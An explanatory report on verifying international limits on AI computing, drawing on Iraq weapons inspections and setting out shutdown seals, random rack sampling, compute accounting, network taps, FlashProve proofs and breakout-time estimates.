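After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons. Later that year, its inspectors first visited Al Hakam, which had been Iraq's main factory for biological weapons. Iraqi officials said that the plant, in the desert south-west of Baghdad, made protein for animal feed. The site was remote and its heavy security was strange for a feed plant, but the inspectors found nothing that disproved the story, and Al Hakam went on operating as a civilian site for several years.

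UNSCOM exposed Iraq's biological weapons programme through import records. It learned from foreign suppliers that in the late 1980s Iraq had bought about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow microbes. Iraq said the medium was for hospital tests, but its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so they had bought enough for almost two centuries. About 17 tonnes of the medium were missing.

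In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological agents at Al Hakam. A few weeks later Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had also loaded the agents into bombs and missile warheads. UNSCOM supervised the demolition of Al Hakam in 1996.

UNSCOM showed that persistent inspectors can expose a disguised plant, and Smithson argues that its success disproves the common belief that biological inspections cannot work. But the inspectors needed four years, and they had the right to go almost anywhere because Iraq had lost a war. The members of the Biological Weapons Convention have never agreed to similar access.

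American intelligence agencies made the opposite mistake in October 2002, when they judged that Iraq was making chemical weapons again and had an active biological weapons programme, most of it larger and more advanced than before the 1991 war. UN inspectors returned in November and had found no evidence of renewed programmes when they left in March 2003, before the American-led invasion. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, found no militarily significant stocks. It reported in 2004 that Iraq had not resumed chemical weapons production after 1991 and had abandoned its biological programme in the mid-1990s.

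Iraq's earlier deception of inspectors at Al Hakam helps explain the error, because it led many analysts to take a lack of evidence as a sign of better concealment. Iraq had also secretly destroyed many of its weapons in 1991 and kept poor records, so foreign governments assumed that the weapons it could not account for still existed.

The CIA also misjudged physical equipment. In the spring of 2003, American forces in Iraq captured two trailers fitted with tanks, pipes and compressors. American experts could examine the trailers for as long as they liked, but the CIA still publicly described them as mobile plants for making biological agents. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that the trailers had almost certainly made hydrogen for weather balloons.

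### From capability to intent

In all these cases inspectors could see at least part of the capability but had to infer intent. An invented example shows how uncertain that inference can be. Suppose a country has 1,000 plants that could make biological agents, and five of them are covers for a weapons programme. Four of the five have much stronger containment than their declared work needs, and so do 5% of the legitimate plants. Inspectors who look for this sign will flag four covers and about fifty legitimate plants, so a flagged plant has only about a 7% chance of being a cover.

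If a second sign is as common in each group as the first, and unrelated to it, about three covers and two or three honest plants will show both. The chance that a plant showing both is a cover then rises to 56%. With a third such sign, it reaches 95%. This is why the growth medium mattered so much at Al Hakam. Separate records revealed the purchase, which had almost no innocent explanation, whereas another odd feature of the building might have had the same explanation as the first.

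The calculation fails if the signs are not independent. The American claim about mobile biological plants in Iraq appeared to rest on several sources, but most of the detail came from one defector, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Inspectors can also start with the wrong estimate of how common cheating is. Those who first saw Al Hakam were perhaps too ready to accept an ordinary explanation, while the analysts of 2002 were so suspicious from the start that weak evidence seemed enough.

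The chemical treaty largely avoids the need for this kind of reasoning about former weapons plants by requiring their owners to destroy the specialised equipment. That works only when lawful work does not require the same equipment. Vaccine makers need fermenters, as companies that train permitted AI models need chips.

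## Keeping AI chips switched off

If governments agree to switch off an AI cluster, they do not have to judge what it is for. Inspectors need only confirm that the declared chips are still there and that none is running. No state appears to have shut down an AI cluster under foreign inspection, so any procedure has to draw on nuclear practice, ordinary electrical safety and a few proposals. The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people.

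Nvidia sells many of its newer chips in racks of 72. Each rack is a tall cabinet that weighs about 1.4 tonnes and draws about 120 kilowatts at full load. A cluster of 100,000 of these chips would fill 1,389 racks and draw about 167 megawatts, not counting the cooling.

### Counting, cutting and unplugging

Inspectors should count the chips before anyone turns them off. They can read the serial numbers printed on the servers, but a host could move a label from one machine to another. Recent Nvidia chips also contain a secret key, added at the factory, which lets a running chip produce a reply that no other chip could. A short test computation shows that the chip works. Inspectors can't run either test once the power is off, and a rack of dead or counterfeit chips looks much like a rack of good ones. A careful count establishes that the listed chips were in the building that day, unless the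 host has copied the keys.

The next step is to cut the power. Electricity reaches the racks through a substation, transformers and a series of switches. Electricians routinely padlock such switches in the off position while they work to prevent anyone from restoring power by mistake, and inspectors could add their own locks and seals. The main switch can be turned off quickly and turned back on almost as quickly, but removing a section of the cable or copper bar that feeds each row of racks takes longer to reverse.

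Cutting the power shows that the normal supply cannot reach the chips. Inspectors also have to trace and disconnect the batteries and backup generators, and look for new cables on later visits. Lights, fire alarms and the inspectors' own cameras still need electricity, which should come through a separate line too small to run many racks.

Workers then disconnect the network. They unplug the outside connection so that no one can operate the machines remotely, and remove the cables between racks so that the racks cannot work together on one large task. But the 72 chips in a rack have their own fast links to one another and could still work as a small cluster. The host could also buy new cables, which are ordinary goods.

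### Seals, meters, cameras and visits

Inspectors could seal each rack at the front and back to show whether anyone has opened its doors since the count. Two seals per rack would come to 2,778 for this cluster. The IAEA has about 23,000 seals on nuclear facilities worldwide, according to figures quoted in the MIRI draft, so a single large data centre would need about an eighth as many. Racks also have side panels and openings for pipes and cables, which door seals would not protect. Sealing the doors of whole halls may be more practical, but one legitimate entry, to fix a leak for instance, would leave inspectors unsure about every rack in the hall.

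A meter on the incoming power line works far better at a closed site than at a busy one. In the working cluster, one rack accounts for 0.07% of the load, well within daily fluctuations. If the closed building uses 100 kilowatts for lights, alarms and cameras, switching on the same rack would more than double the reading. The meter measures only the power on that line, so it would miss power that arrives by another route, and someone could also tamper with it. Fuel deliveries or a warm roof might then reveal that the host is running the chips. Signs of heat are also easier to interpret when a building is supposed to be cold.

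Even an accurate meter would not detect chips taken out of the building to run elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart give this as the main reason for putting cameras in data centres. Moving a whole rack requires lifting equipment and a lorry, so a camera at the loading bay should catch it, but one person can push a single server out on a trolley. The cameras also need batteries to keep recording during a power cut.

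Inspectors can check all these measures through unannounced visits, in which they compare serial numbers, look for new cables, and confirm that the meter and cameras are the ones they installed. A visit gives certainty only about the day it happens, and the host may get some warning from visa applications or flight bookings. The MIRI draft suggests, as one possible rule, that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. Inspectors who live near the site would avoid the journey, and the draft cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant.

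### How many racks to open

Inspectors who want to check the chips themselves cannot open 1,389 racks on every visit, but they can check a random sample. Call a rack altered if the host has removed chips from it or swapped them for dummies. If there are N racks, the host has altered k of them and inspectors check n, the chance that they miss every altered rack is

(N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − n − k + 1)/(N − k + 1).

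There is one fraction for each altered rack. Suppose the host has altered 14 racks, about 1% of the total, and inspectors check 267. The inspectors miss all 14 only if every one of them is among the 1,122 unchecked racks. The chance of that is 1,122/1,389, or 81%, for the first altered rack, and slightly less for each of the others. Multiplying the 14 fractions gives just under 5%, so the inspectors have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered rack. A good approximation for the number of checks is

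n ≈ (1 − 0.05^(1/k)) × (N − (k − 1)/2).

Inspectors must check 1,320 racks, or 95% of the total, if the host has altered only one, but 29 are enough if it has altered a tenth of them. At fifteen minutes a rack, four teams would need about two days to check 267 racks and about ten days to check 1,320.

The formula assumes that every rack is equally likely to be chosen. If the host can keep inspectors out of one hall, or persuade them to start with the racks nearest the door, the 95% figure no longer applies. Each side may also suspect the other of fixing the draw, so each can write down a secret number, and they can then reveal both numbers at the same time and use the sum to select the racks. The formula also assumes that the host cannot restore an altered rack between the draw and the check, and that inspectors recognise every altered rack they check. If they recognised only 80% of them,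 they would need to check roughly 330 racks instead of 267.

Inspectors could also spread the work over several visits. If they checked 50 racks a week, choosing again at random each time, they would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one of the 14 altered racks on each visit, and a 95% chance of finding one within six visits. Six visits would require 300 checks instead of 267 and could delay detection by more than a month.

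*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) argues from the history of nuclear verification that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking and planning. That advice fits high limits on computation better than low ones, because inspectors enforcing a low limit need to find smaller violations. Under the invented limit of 100 million chip-hours used earlier, the 1,008 chips in 14 racks would need eleven years to finish a forbidden computation, so inspectors could concentrate on finding larger violations. The MIRI draft sets a much lower limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which its commentary estimates 16 H100s could reach in two years. On the same assumptions, the 14 racks would reach it in about twelve days even if their chips were no faster than H100s, and one rack would need a little over five months.

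With a limit as low as MIRI's, inspectors cannot ignore a single rack, but sampling is a poor way to find one. The meter should detect one rack running in a closed building, and the cameras should record the removal of a whole rack. Sampling is more useful for finding widespread substitution that the meter and cameras have missed.

### What MIRI proposes

Under the MIRI draft, each government would have 120 days to find every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a declared facility. Large data centres could stay where they are, in private hands, while owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely. Governments would give a joint technical body a register of the chips' locations, types, serial numbers and network connections, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the body's approval.

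Broken and surplus chips would count as working until the technical body had certified their destruction, and nobody could salvage parts without permission. This rule is sensible because a host could otherwise report working chips as scrap.

The 120-day deadline looks tight for chips that will stay in use. The draft's commentary accepts that governments may first have to build more data centre space, which often takes much longer. Chips that will stay off are easier to gather because they need a dry, secure building but hardly any power or cooling.

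Under the draft's main rule on idle chips, the owner of a cluster must power its chips off if the technical body concludes that its methods cannot show that the cluster is free of prohibited work. Inspectors or approved devices must then continually verify that the chips stay off. The rule's weakness is that the United States and China could each veto the technical body's decisions, so either country could apparently block an order to switch off its own chips.

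The commentary suggests that governments could start with the largest sites. They might declare and centralise data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30. This order suits inspectors because larger sites are easier to find. The commentary rates a site of 100,000 chips as easy to find, one of 10,000 as probably easy, one of 1,000 as uncertain, and sites below 100 as quite difficult. It also argues that staging would give states more opportunities to hide chips while inspectors dealt with the big sites. Banning all chip movements from the first day would reduce that risk.

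Gathering chips in a few places also makes them easier for other governments to disable if the host breaks the agreement. MIRI's team considers this an advantage because it discourages cheating. A host may see it as a reason to refuse, especially if it expects to need the chips in a war.

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rate how ready the necessary tools are. Periodic inspections and continuous monitoring of data centres get the top grade, which means no technological obstacle remains. Gathering chips in declared data centres gets the middle grade because it would take significant effort in practice. Location tracking built into the chips gets the lowest grade, which is for tools without a working prototype. They call the ratings preliminary. All three also worked on the draft treaty, and Scher co-wrote the earlier study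 of verification with Thiergart, so these proposals are less independent than their number suggests.

The paper on halting AI describes a monitoring system that could either require a complete shutdown of chips or allow some verified work to be approved. In one of its scenarios, governments act only after AI has done substantial harm. They respond to the emergency first and set up lasting controls on computing afterwards.

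### Where to keep the chips

The host could leave the switched-off chips where they are, move them to a guarded store, remove essential parts or destroy the chips.

| Option | What the host needs for a restart | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Left in place | Power, cooling and network connections | The cluster remains almost complete |
| Guarded store | The chips back, and an equipped hall for them | Chips could disappear on the way |
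| Parts removed | The same parts or replacements | The host may have spares |
| Destroyed | New chips | The owner loses the whole investment |

Leaving the chips in place is the fastest option and the easiest to agree on, because the owner keeps everything. It also requires the most inspection, since every site needs its own meters, cameras and visits for as long as the shutdown lasts.

A guarded store has fewer doors to watch than a data centre, and it can be in a building without enough electricity to run the chips. The 1,389 racks are delicate and weigh about 1,900 tonnes in total, so moving them would take perhaps a hundred lorry loads, and inspectors would have to check each load at both ends. A government could still break into a store on its own territory, as Iran could have done with its stored centrifuges at Natanz, but this would be conspicuous because lorries would have to return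 to take the racks away.

The protection gained by removing parts depends on how hard those parts are to replace. Many companies sell power supplies and cables, so a host could quietly buy a second set. The switches that link the 72 chips inside a rack are harder to replace because they come from Nvidia and fit only certain racks. Inspectors would need to store the switches at a different site from the chips and count the host's spares, a lesson from the Arak reactor tubes. The power also has to stay off, because a rack without its switches may still run smaller jobs.

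Destroying chips requires the least inspection afterwards, because once inspectors have identified a chip and watched a machine shred it, they never have to check it again. They have to identify each chip properly, or the host could shred dead chips and keep the good ones. Destroying 100,000 H100s would cost about $3 billion at the MIRI draft's 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16. A government would also take longer to break the agreement if its chips had been destroyed, though MIRI's team doubts that this benefit is clearly worth the cost.

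The longer AI chips stay switched off, the less storing them differs commercially from destroying them. Better chips usually replace them within a few years, so an owner whose chips are off for five years loses most of their value anyway. Those chips could still run a prohibited computation. For a shutdown of a few months, leaving the chips in place under seal seems reasonable. For one that may last many years, governments should consider moving the chips to a guarded store, keeping the internal switches elsewhere, and compensating the owners.

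### Why a shutdown could come before limited operation

David (in Somerville) (2026) says in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a review from December, that the technical tools for verification are not ready. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down and checking them by other means, such as inspectors and satellites. With better tools, the data centres could restart. The argument is sound because verifying a shutdown requires much less information than verifying what running chips are doing. The reviewer's opinion alone should not carry much weight, since he says he is not an expert and used AI heavily in his research and writing.

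An inspector standing beside a running computer can learn almost nothing about what it is calculating without special equipment. At a shut-down cluster, the inspector can check that a cable is missing and read a meter. The owner can also remove the drives that hold model weights and customers' data before inspectors arrive, so they see fewer secrets.

Padlocks, seals, cameras and electricity meters are mature products, and nuclear inspectors already take random samples. Nobody seems to have tested these methods together on a large data centre, let alone against a host that was trying to cheat. A trial at one hall would show how often seals break by accident and how long it takes to check a rack. Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed access to the sites. Getting access is a political problem that has stopped nuclear inspections too.

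The tools for checking running chips are at an earlier stage. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clipped a sensor around the power supply of an AI chip and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, inference and training. A program fitted only to data from idling and inference flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of training, including training disguised in five ways. It also detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

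Kimpson's method depends on an honest recording of permitted work. When the recording lacked idle time, the monitor gave an alarm during 99.97% of later idling, a failure that inspectors would notice at once. A host that secretly trained a model during the recording could do more damage, because the monitor might then give no alarm during later hidden training. A cluster without power does not need such a recording, since its chips should draw no current. The monitor also gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, and at that rate 100,000 separately monitored chips would produce over 11,000 an hour.

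Another prototype, FlashProve, produces a mathematical proof that a particular model gave a particular reply. Anthropic built it with outside researchers and released it in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that it needs about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference. Proving a random 1% of replies would therefore add about 72% to the total GPU time. The proofs would show which model produced those replies, but not whether the chips had also done other work.

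*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published by MIRI, describes a more complete system. Devices on the network cables would record a cluster's traffic, and a secure computer would repeat some of the cluster's calculations and report only facts that both sides had agreed to disclose. Neither government would have to trust any single digital component, because the system would repeat and cross-check the calculations. This is a design, and putting it into service would require both governments to examine the equipment closely. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports on a May meeting where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed many of the same techniques. In August, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described a small group of engineers still working on the technology.

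Barnett and colleagues are more optimistic about controls at the level of the data centre, to which they give their top readiness grade. These controls include switches for disabling chips, limits on the connections between chips, and attempts to infer what the chips are doing from external measurements. The grade seems too generous for external measurements, since Kimpson's experiment sixteen months later still left the recording problem unsolved.

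Limiting the connections between chips is a better candidate for an early, partial restart. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster links than inference does, so the MIRI draft suggests that slow network cables could allow inference while making large-scale training impractical. Inspectors could check the cables by sight. They would still have to deal with the fast links inside each rack, and new training methods might need less communication between chips.

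## Finding unused computing time in a working data centre

A data centre that serves customers all day can still hold a large reserve of computing time. Owners buy enough chips for the busiest hour, so some are idle at night. A busy chip may also run far below its theoretical speed. According to Baker and colleagues, chips achieve from below 1% to around 90% of that speed, depending on the job, the hardware and the programming. A host that can do its permitted work faster than inspectors expect could use the time it saves for a prohibited job while every chip still looked busy.

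Compute accounting is meant to put an upper limit on this reserve. The host declares every job its chips ran, with the code, data and results. The inspecting party repeats a random sample of these jobs on machines that both sides trust. If the results match, inspectors work out how many chip-hours the declared jobs needed and subtract them from the chip-hours available. They treat any remainder as time the host could have used to cheat, so the host also has to show that its idle chips were idle.

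### A month's accounts

A cluster of 100,000 chips has 100,000 × 24 × 30 = 72 million chip-hours in thirty days. If the host can explain 95% of them, 3.6 million remain, the equivalent of 5,000 chips working full time. Assume each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, about 40% of an H100's theoretical peak. That comes to 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per chip-hour, so the unexplained time is enough for

3.6 million × 1.44 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a month.

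The host could therefore exceed a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP in about two months. The table also includes the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty.

| Share explained | Unexplained chip-hours a month | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3,600,000 | 58 days | 6 days |
| 99% | 720,000 | 9½ months | 29 days |
| 99.9% | 72,000 | 8 years | 9½ months |

These times are for one site. A host with ten such sites, each with 95% of its computing time explained, could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in six days if it could combine the remaining 5% from each.

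Whether 95% is good enough depends on the treaty's aim. An online article, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, gives more than 95% as one threshold for verification to substantially slow training with today's algorithms. A developer could do about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three months with all 100,000 chips, but would need five years with 5% of them. That delay is substantial, but a treaty with a fixed limit of 10²⁵ FLOP needs much better accounts. The article's author knew of no prototype that reached even 95%.

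The article's second option is to wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, so that a hidden job keeps losing its progress. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the MIRI working paper, describes how inspectors could fill the memory with random data, leaving no room for anything else, and then ask for randomly chosen parts of it back. The paper estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a pod (a group of up to a few hundred chips) and hours for its storage drives, which is too slow to repeat every few minutes.

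### Repeating a sample of the work

During training, the host saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at different stages. Inspectors choose a checkpoint at random, run the declared code on the declared data from that point, and check whether they arrive at the next one. They test only part of the run because repeating all of it would require a cluster as large as the host's. For inference, they put a sample of the recorded questions through the declared model and compare its answers with the recorded ones.

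Inspectors can check the declared work by repeating a small sample of it. Suppose the host divides its 68.4 million declared chip-hours into equal pieces and fakes 1% of them. Inspectors who repeat about 300 pieces chosen at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one fake. If there are 10,000 pieces, repeating 300 would occupy about 2,850 chips for a month. Dividing the work into a million pieces would reduce that to about 29 chips, provided the model fits in their memory, but the host would have to save its progress a hundred times as often.

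If all 300 pieces match, up to about 1% of the declared work could still be fake. That would add 684,000 chip-hours, raising the possible reserve from 3.6 million to about 4.3 million.

Results may not match exactly even when the operator is honest, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. Baker and colleagues think operators can remove this variation with little overhead for inference. For training, they cite experiments in which it was small compared with the signs of cheating.

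A dishonest host would try to invent records that pass the test. It could write "training" code that copies in finished weights hidden in the data. It could also join parts of several runs and present them as one. Only the few joins would fail to reproduce, so a random sample would probably miss them.

Baker and colleagues suggest several defences, building on earlier research. The host would have to start from random weights and use its data in a random order, neither of which it could choose. Inspectors would also test whether each checkpoint had memorised the data it had just seen. A random order defeats any trick that depends on arranging the data, but it doesn't work when a model generates its own training data as it learns, as in some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Researchers have done only limited testing of these defences, and somebody may find a new attack.

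The host could also exaggerate how much computing its permitted work required. It might declare the same job twice, which inspectors can look for, or pad the declared code with pointless calculations that it never runs. Baker and colleagues consider the padding harder to counter.

### Six kinds of evidence

Repeating declared work cannot reveal a job that the host did not declare. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify an agreement on its own, though a host would find it harder to evade several at once.

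| Layer | What it offers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Signed records of each job | Skilled attackers may break them |
| Network taps | Copies of data passing between chips | Huge volumes and no complete method of analysis |
| Power and other physical sensors | Measurements of the chips' activity | Converting them into amounts of computation |
| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff | The host may involve only a few loyal people |
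| Staff interviews | Contradictions and slips | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Evidence from spying | Hard to show to other governments |

The chips themselves could provide the most detailed evidence. With a feature called secure boot, a chip starts only with approved system software, which could sign a record of every job. But the host keeps the chips in its own building and may also control the companies that designed them. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were found in 2024 in security features made by Intel and its competitor AMD. Manufacturers usually cannot repair flaws in finished hardware. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

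Governments could use the three methods that rely on people soonest. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini, so a large project gives many people a chance to notice a violation. The host might watch its staff for informers, so a treaty could require it to send many employees on routine private visits to an office run by the inspecting party. Inspectors there could show each employee part of the host's declaration and ask whether it was accurate. These methods probably work less well against a hidden job in a working data centre than against a secret site, because the host would not need to build anything and a small team could run the job.

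### From electricity to computation

Meters inside the building can measure each server's electricity use much more precisely than outsiders can estimate it. Baker and colleagues suggest putting them on the power supply to each server. Measuring every chip separately would be more accurate but could require changes to the servers. A single meter for the whole building would also include the electricity used for cooling.

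It is fairly easy to tell with a meter whether a chip is idle, but much harder to work out how much computation a busy chip has done. Baker and colleagues outline three possible ways to do this.

The first is to assume that the host did its declared work efficiently:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × efficiency).

The result depends heavily on the efficiency that inspectors assume. If the honest host in the monthly example runs its chips at 40% of their peak but inspectors assume 50%, the explained share of chip-hours falls from 95% to 76%, and 17 million chip-hours look suspicious. Underestimating efficiency is more dangerous. If inspectors assume 40% and the host can secretly reach 50%, it can hide almost 14 million chip-hours, nearly four times the 5% left unexplained in the accounts.

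Baker and colleagues want inspectors to assume a high but achievable efficiency and help honest hosts reach it. If the accounts still show a discrepancy, inspectors could ask for an explanation, then investigate, and only later demand that the host temporarily pause the cluster.

The second method is to multiply the electricity used by the number of operations a chip performs per unit of energy. That number changes with the type of calculation, the amount of data the chip moves to and from memory, and the chip's clock speed. The weather can also affect a cluster's output. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, the speed varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day. Chips often repeat a calculation during training because that is faster than fetching a stored result, so they perform more operations than training requires. A treaty could limit this repetition, though this would make training less efficient.

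A host with several types of server could exploit the second method. Suppose that, for the same electricity, one server can do 100 units of job A or 200 of job B, and another can do 200 of A or 100 of B. The host could claim to have given each server its slower job, for a total of 200 units, while giving each its faster job and doing 400. To prevent this, inspectors could require the host to assign jobs to servers efficiently.

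The third method compares the pattern of power use over time with the pattern that the declared job should produce. Kimpson's sensor used such patterns to distinguish training from inference. Compute accounting would need finer distinctions, because a host might finish a permitted job in fewer chip-hours while keeping its usual pattern. Baker and colleagues suggest combining this method with the first, since a secret improvement in efficiency might change the pattern.

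### Taps on the network cables

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. Taps between individual chips would reveal the most, but those links carry terabytes a second and often use the chip manufacturer's proprietary technology. Taps between servers are easier to fit. They would handle about 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so inspectors would have to keep only samples or analyse the data immediately. They would also miss any work that stayed inside one server.

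Even complete recordings of a cluster's traffic would not yet let inspectors show that it had run only the declared program. They would have to either predict the traffic that program should produce or reconstruct the program from the recorded traffic, which Baker and colleagues call an unsolved problem.

MIRI's design records traffic and uses taps to calculate a hash for each batch. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The inspecting party receives only the hashes, and the host keeps the data. Inspectors later choose some hashes at random, and the host must bring the matching data into a sealed room in the data centre. The host fails the test if the data is missing or has a different hash.

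Machines in the room reconstruct the customer's request from the data, repeat the computation and check whether the treaty allowed it. The host, the inspecting party and a third party each supply their own machines, and a verdict leaves the room only if the machines agree. Inspectors could return to old hashes years later with better software, so a cheating host would also have to worry about future methods.

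The taps would normally be on the cables that carry questions and answers in and out of a pod, which are much slower than the links inside it. This arrangement suits inference, but monitoring training would require either a perimeter around a much larger group of chips or taps on the faster links.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, Oxford, 2026) applies a similar idea to a data centre's connections with the outside world. The paper's "Secure Gateway Device" would hash all data entering or leaving. It would also overwrite unused parts of the network messages and change their timing, because a host could hide information in either.

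The Oxford device is meant to stop the host from secretly sending out the results of a hidden job, though it would not prevent the job from running. Small results are harder to stop than large ones, and a dangerous answer could fit on a page, while the weights of a large model might take up a terabyte. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes, as a third option, repeating enough of a cluster's output to leave less than 0.01% of its capacity for hidden messages. On a full 100-gigabit connection, even 0.01% would be enough to send a terabyte in about nine days. Guards would also have to stop anyone from carrying the results out on a drive.

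Neither system is ready for a treaty. The Oxford paper contains a schematic design, and Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The MIRI paper is a working draft, also by Cankaya, so the two are not independent. Its goal is equipment that governments could deploy within weeks or months, at less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors and ideally less than 1%. The timetable looks optimistic, because the draft leaves open what traffic enters and leaves an AI data centre and how to install the taps securely and supply them with power.

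### Slow links between groups of chips

Inspectors may not need to know what every chip is doing if they can prevent large groups of chips from working together. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow connection to everything else. Like the slow cables in MIRI's draft treaty, that connection would be fast enough for text answers but too slow for the updates that chips exchange in training. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see the host's code.

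Suppose a group of 128 chips produces 100,000 tokens, or fragments of words, per second. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that sending tokens to a customer one at a time adds about 200 bytes of formatting to each, so the group needs a connection of about 20 megabytes a second. To train a model with 100 billion weights across several groups, each group might have to send 200 gigabytes after every step. At that speed, each transfer would take nearly three hours, and the transfers for a run of 100,000 steps would take 32 years.

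The barrier is much lower if the chips can train with fewer exchanges. If they sent updates only once every 500 steps, the transfers would take 23 days. Inspectors could respond by requiring the host to remove the formatting. They could then make the connection about fifty times slower, and the transfers would take more than three years. But at that speed an honest host would need almost a month to load a new one-terabyte model. A fast line that carried data only into the group would solve this problem without letting the group send out its updates quickly.

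The host could also train a model within one group. At the speed assumed earlier, 128 chips would need about six years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, but only seven and a half months to reach 10²⁴. For a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, slow connections between groups look more practical than accounting for over 99% of a cluster's time. They are less useful against reinforcement learning, which can spend much of its computing on inference. They also do not stop the host from running a forbidden model that fits inside one group.

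### What a FlashProve proof covers

A proof made with Anthropic's FlashProve lets inspectors confirm which model produced an answer without repeating the computation or seeing the model's weights. Anthropic built this prototype system with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights that uses about 17 billion for each token.

The host first creates a mathematical commitment to the model's weights, so that it can't secretly substitute another model later. The commitment takes about 39 minutes to create and covers roughly 16 million requests, according to Help Net Security. A single H100 can then generate proofs at about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 20 seconds.

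Proving an answer took about 72 times the GPU time ordinarily needed to produce it, rising to about 94 times at the heaviest load the team tested. At 72 times, a host willing to use an extra 1% of its computing time could prove one answer in 7,200. A host that gave 10 million answers a month could therefore prove about 1,400 of them, more than enough to reveal that another model had produced 1% of the answers. The host would have to record all its answers before inspectors chose which ones to test.

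Anthropic calls FlashProve a prototype, and its security still needs checking. The team used a proof assistant, software that checks mathematical arguments, to show that the protocol is sound. But the team does not guarantee that the published paper, the checked protocol and the working code all match.

Proving a declared answer does not rule out other work on the same chip. If a chip spends 36 minutes of each hour answering customers, the host could prove every answer and still use the other 24 minutes to train a forbidden model. FlashProve could replace repeating a sample of the inference work, but inspectors would still need meters, taps or some other method to account for the rest of the hour.

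### Protecting the host's secrets

A host has good reason to fear that inspection equipment will be used to spy on it. An AI company's weights and code are among its most valuable secrets, and its customers' data may be sensitive too. A dishonest inspecting party could build a tap that secretly transmits this information or sabotages the cluster.

Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use the same simple, openly published device designs. The host could scan every device before installation and take some apart at random. The inspecting party would need sealed cases and regular checks to guard against tampering.

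MIRI's design also lets the host monitor everything the taps send out. An optical splitter sends the same light to the host and the inspecting party. The host can calculate each hash from its own copy of the traffic and confirm that the tap has sent nothing else. Information could still be hidden in the timing or colour of the light, so the host's equipment converts the signal to electricity and back to light, and changes its timing before sending it on. A second splitter lets the inspecting party check that the host has not changed the hashes.

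The sealed room is a greater risk, because the inspecting party's machines would handle real weights and customer data there. The room might need only three racks, so the host could guard it far more strictly than a whole data centre. Its machines would connect to the outside only through a few closely watched links. One of these would carry the inspectors' requests and allow data to travel only inwards. Normally the room would send out little more than the hashes it had checked.

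Even so little output can leak information. A machine could be rigged to fail on purpose, and each failure could give the inspecting party one bit. At ten failures a day, it could leak a 256-bit encryption key in less than a month. Under MIRI's design, both sides therefore agree on how many failures to allow before an investigation begins. They would need trials to set that number, because machines that haven't been rigged sometimes fail too.

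## How quickly a shut plant could produce again

Breakout time is hard to measure because a state that complies with an agreement never shows how quickly it could resume production. Analysts usually have to estimate it from the condition of the plant. Occasionally they can compare an estimate with a real restart, such as North Korea's two at Yongbyon.

### From a list of jobs to a date

To estimate conversion time, analysts list every job between the decision to restart and the first output, judge how long each would take, and work out which jobs have to wait for others. One crew can repair pumps while another makes fuel, but the fuel has to be made before anyone can load it. The conversion time is the length of whichever chain of dependent jobs takes the most time, so finishing a job outside that chain early doesn't shorten it.

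North Korea, for example, shut its Yongbyon complex in July 2007, and in early 2008 its workers were disabling equipment there under American supervision. Hecker (2008) estimated how long the main repairs would take in *Report of Visit to the Democratic People's Republic of North Korea (DPRK)*.

| Job | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Restore the reactor's cooling | One year, according to the chief engineer; probably much less, according to Hecker |
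| Finish a new load of fuel from rods in storage | Close to one year |
| Reconnect the front end of the reprocessing plant | Months |

A single crew doing these jobs in turn might need over two years. Separate crews working at the same time could finish in about a year, and the fuel work would probably be done last.

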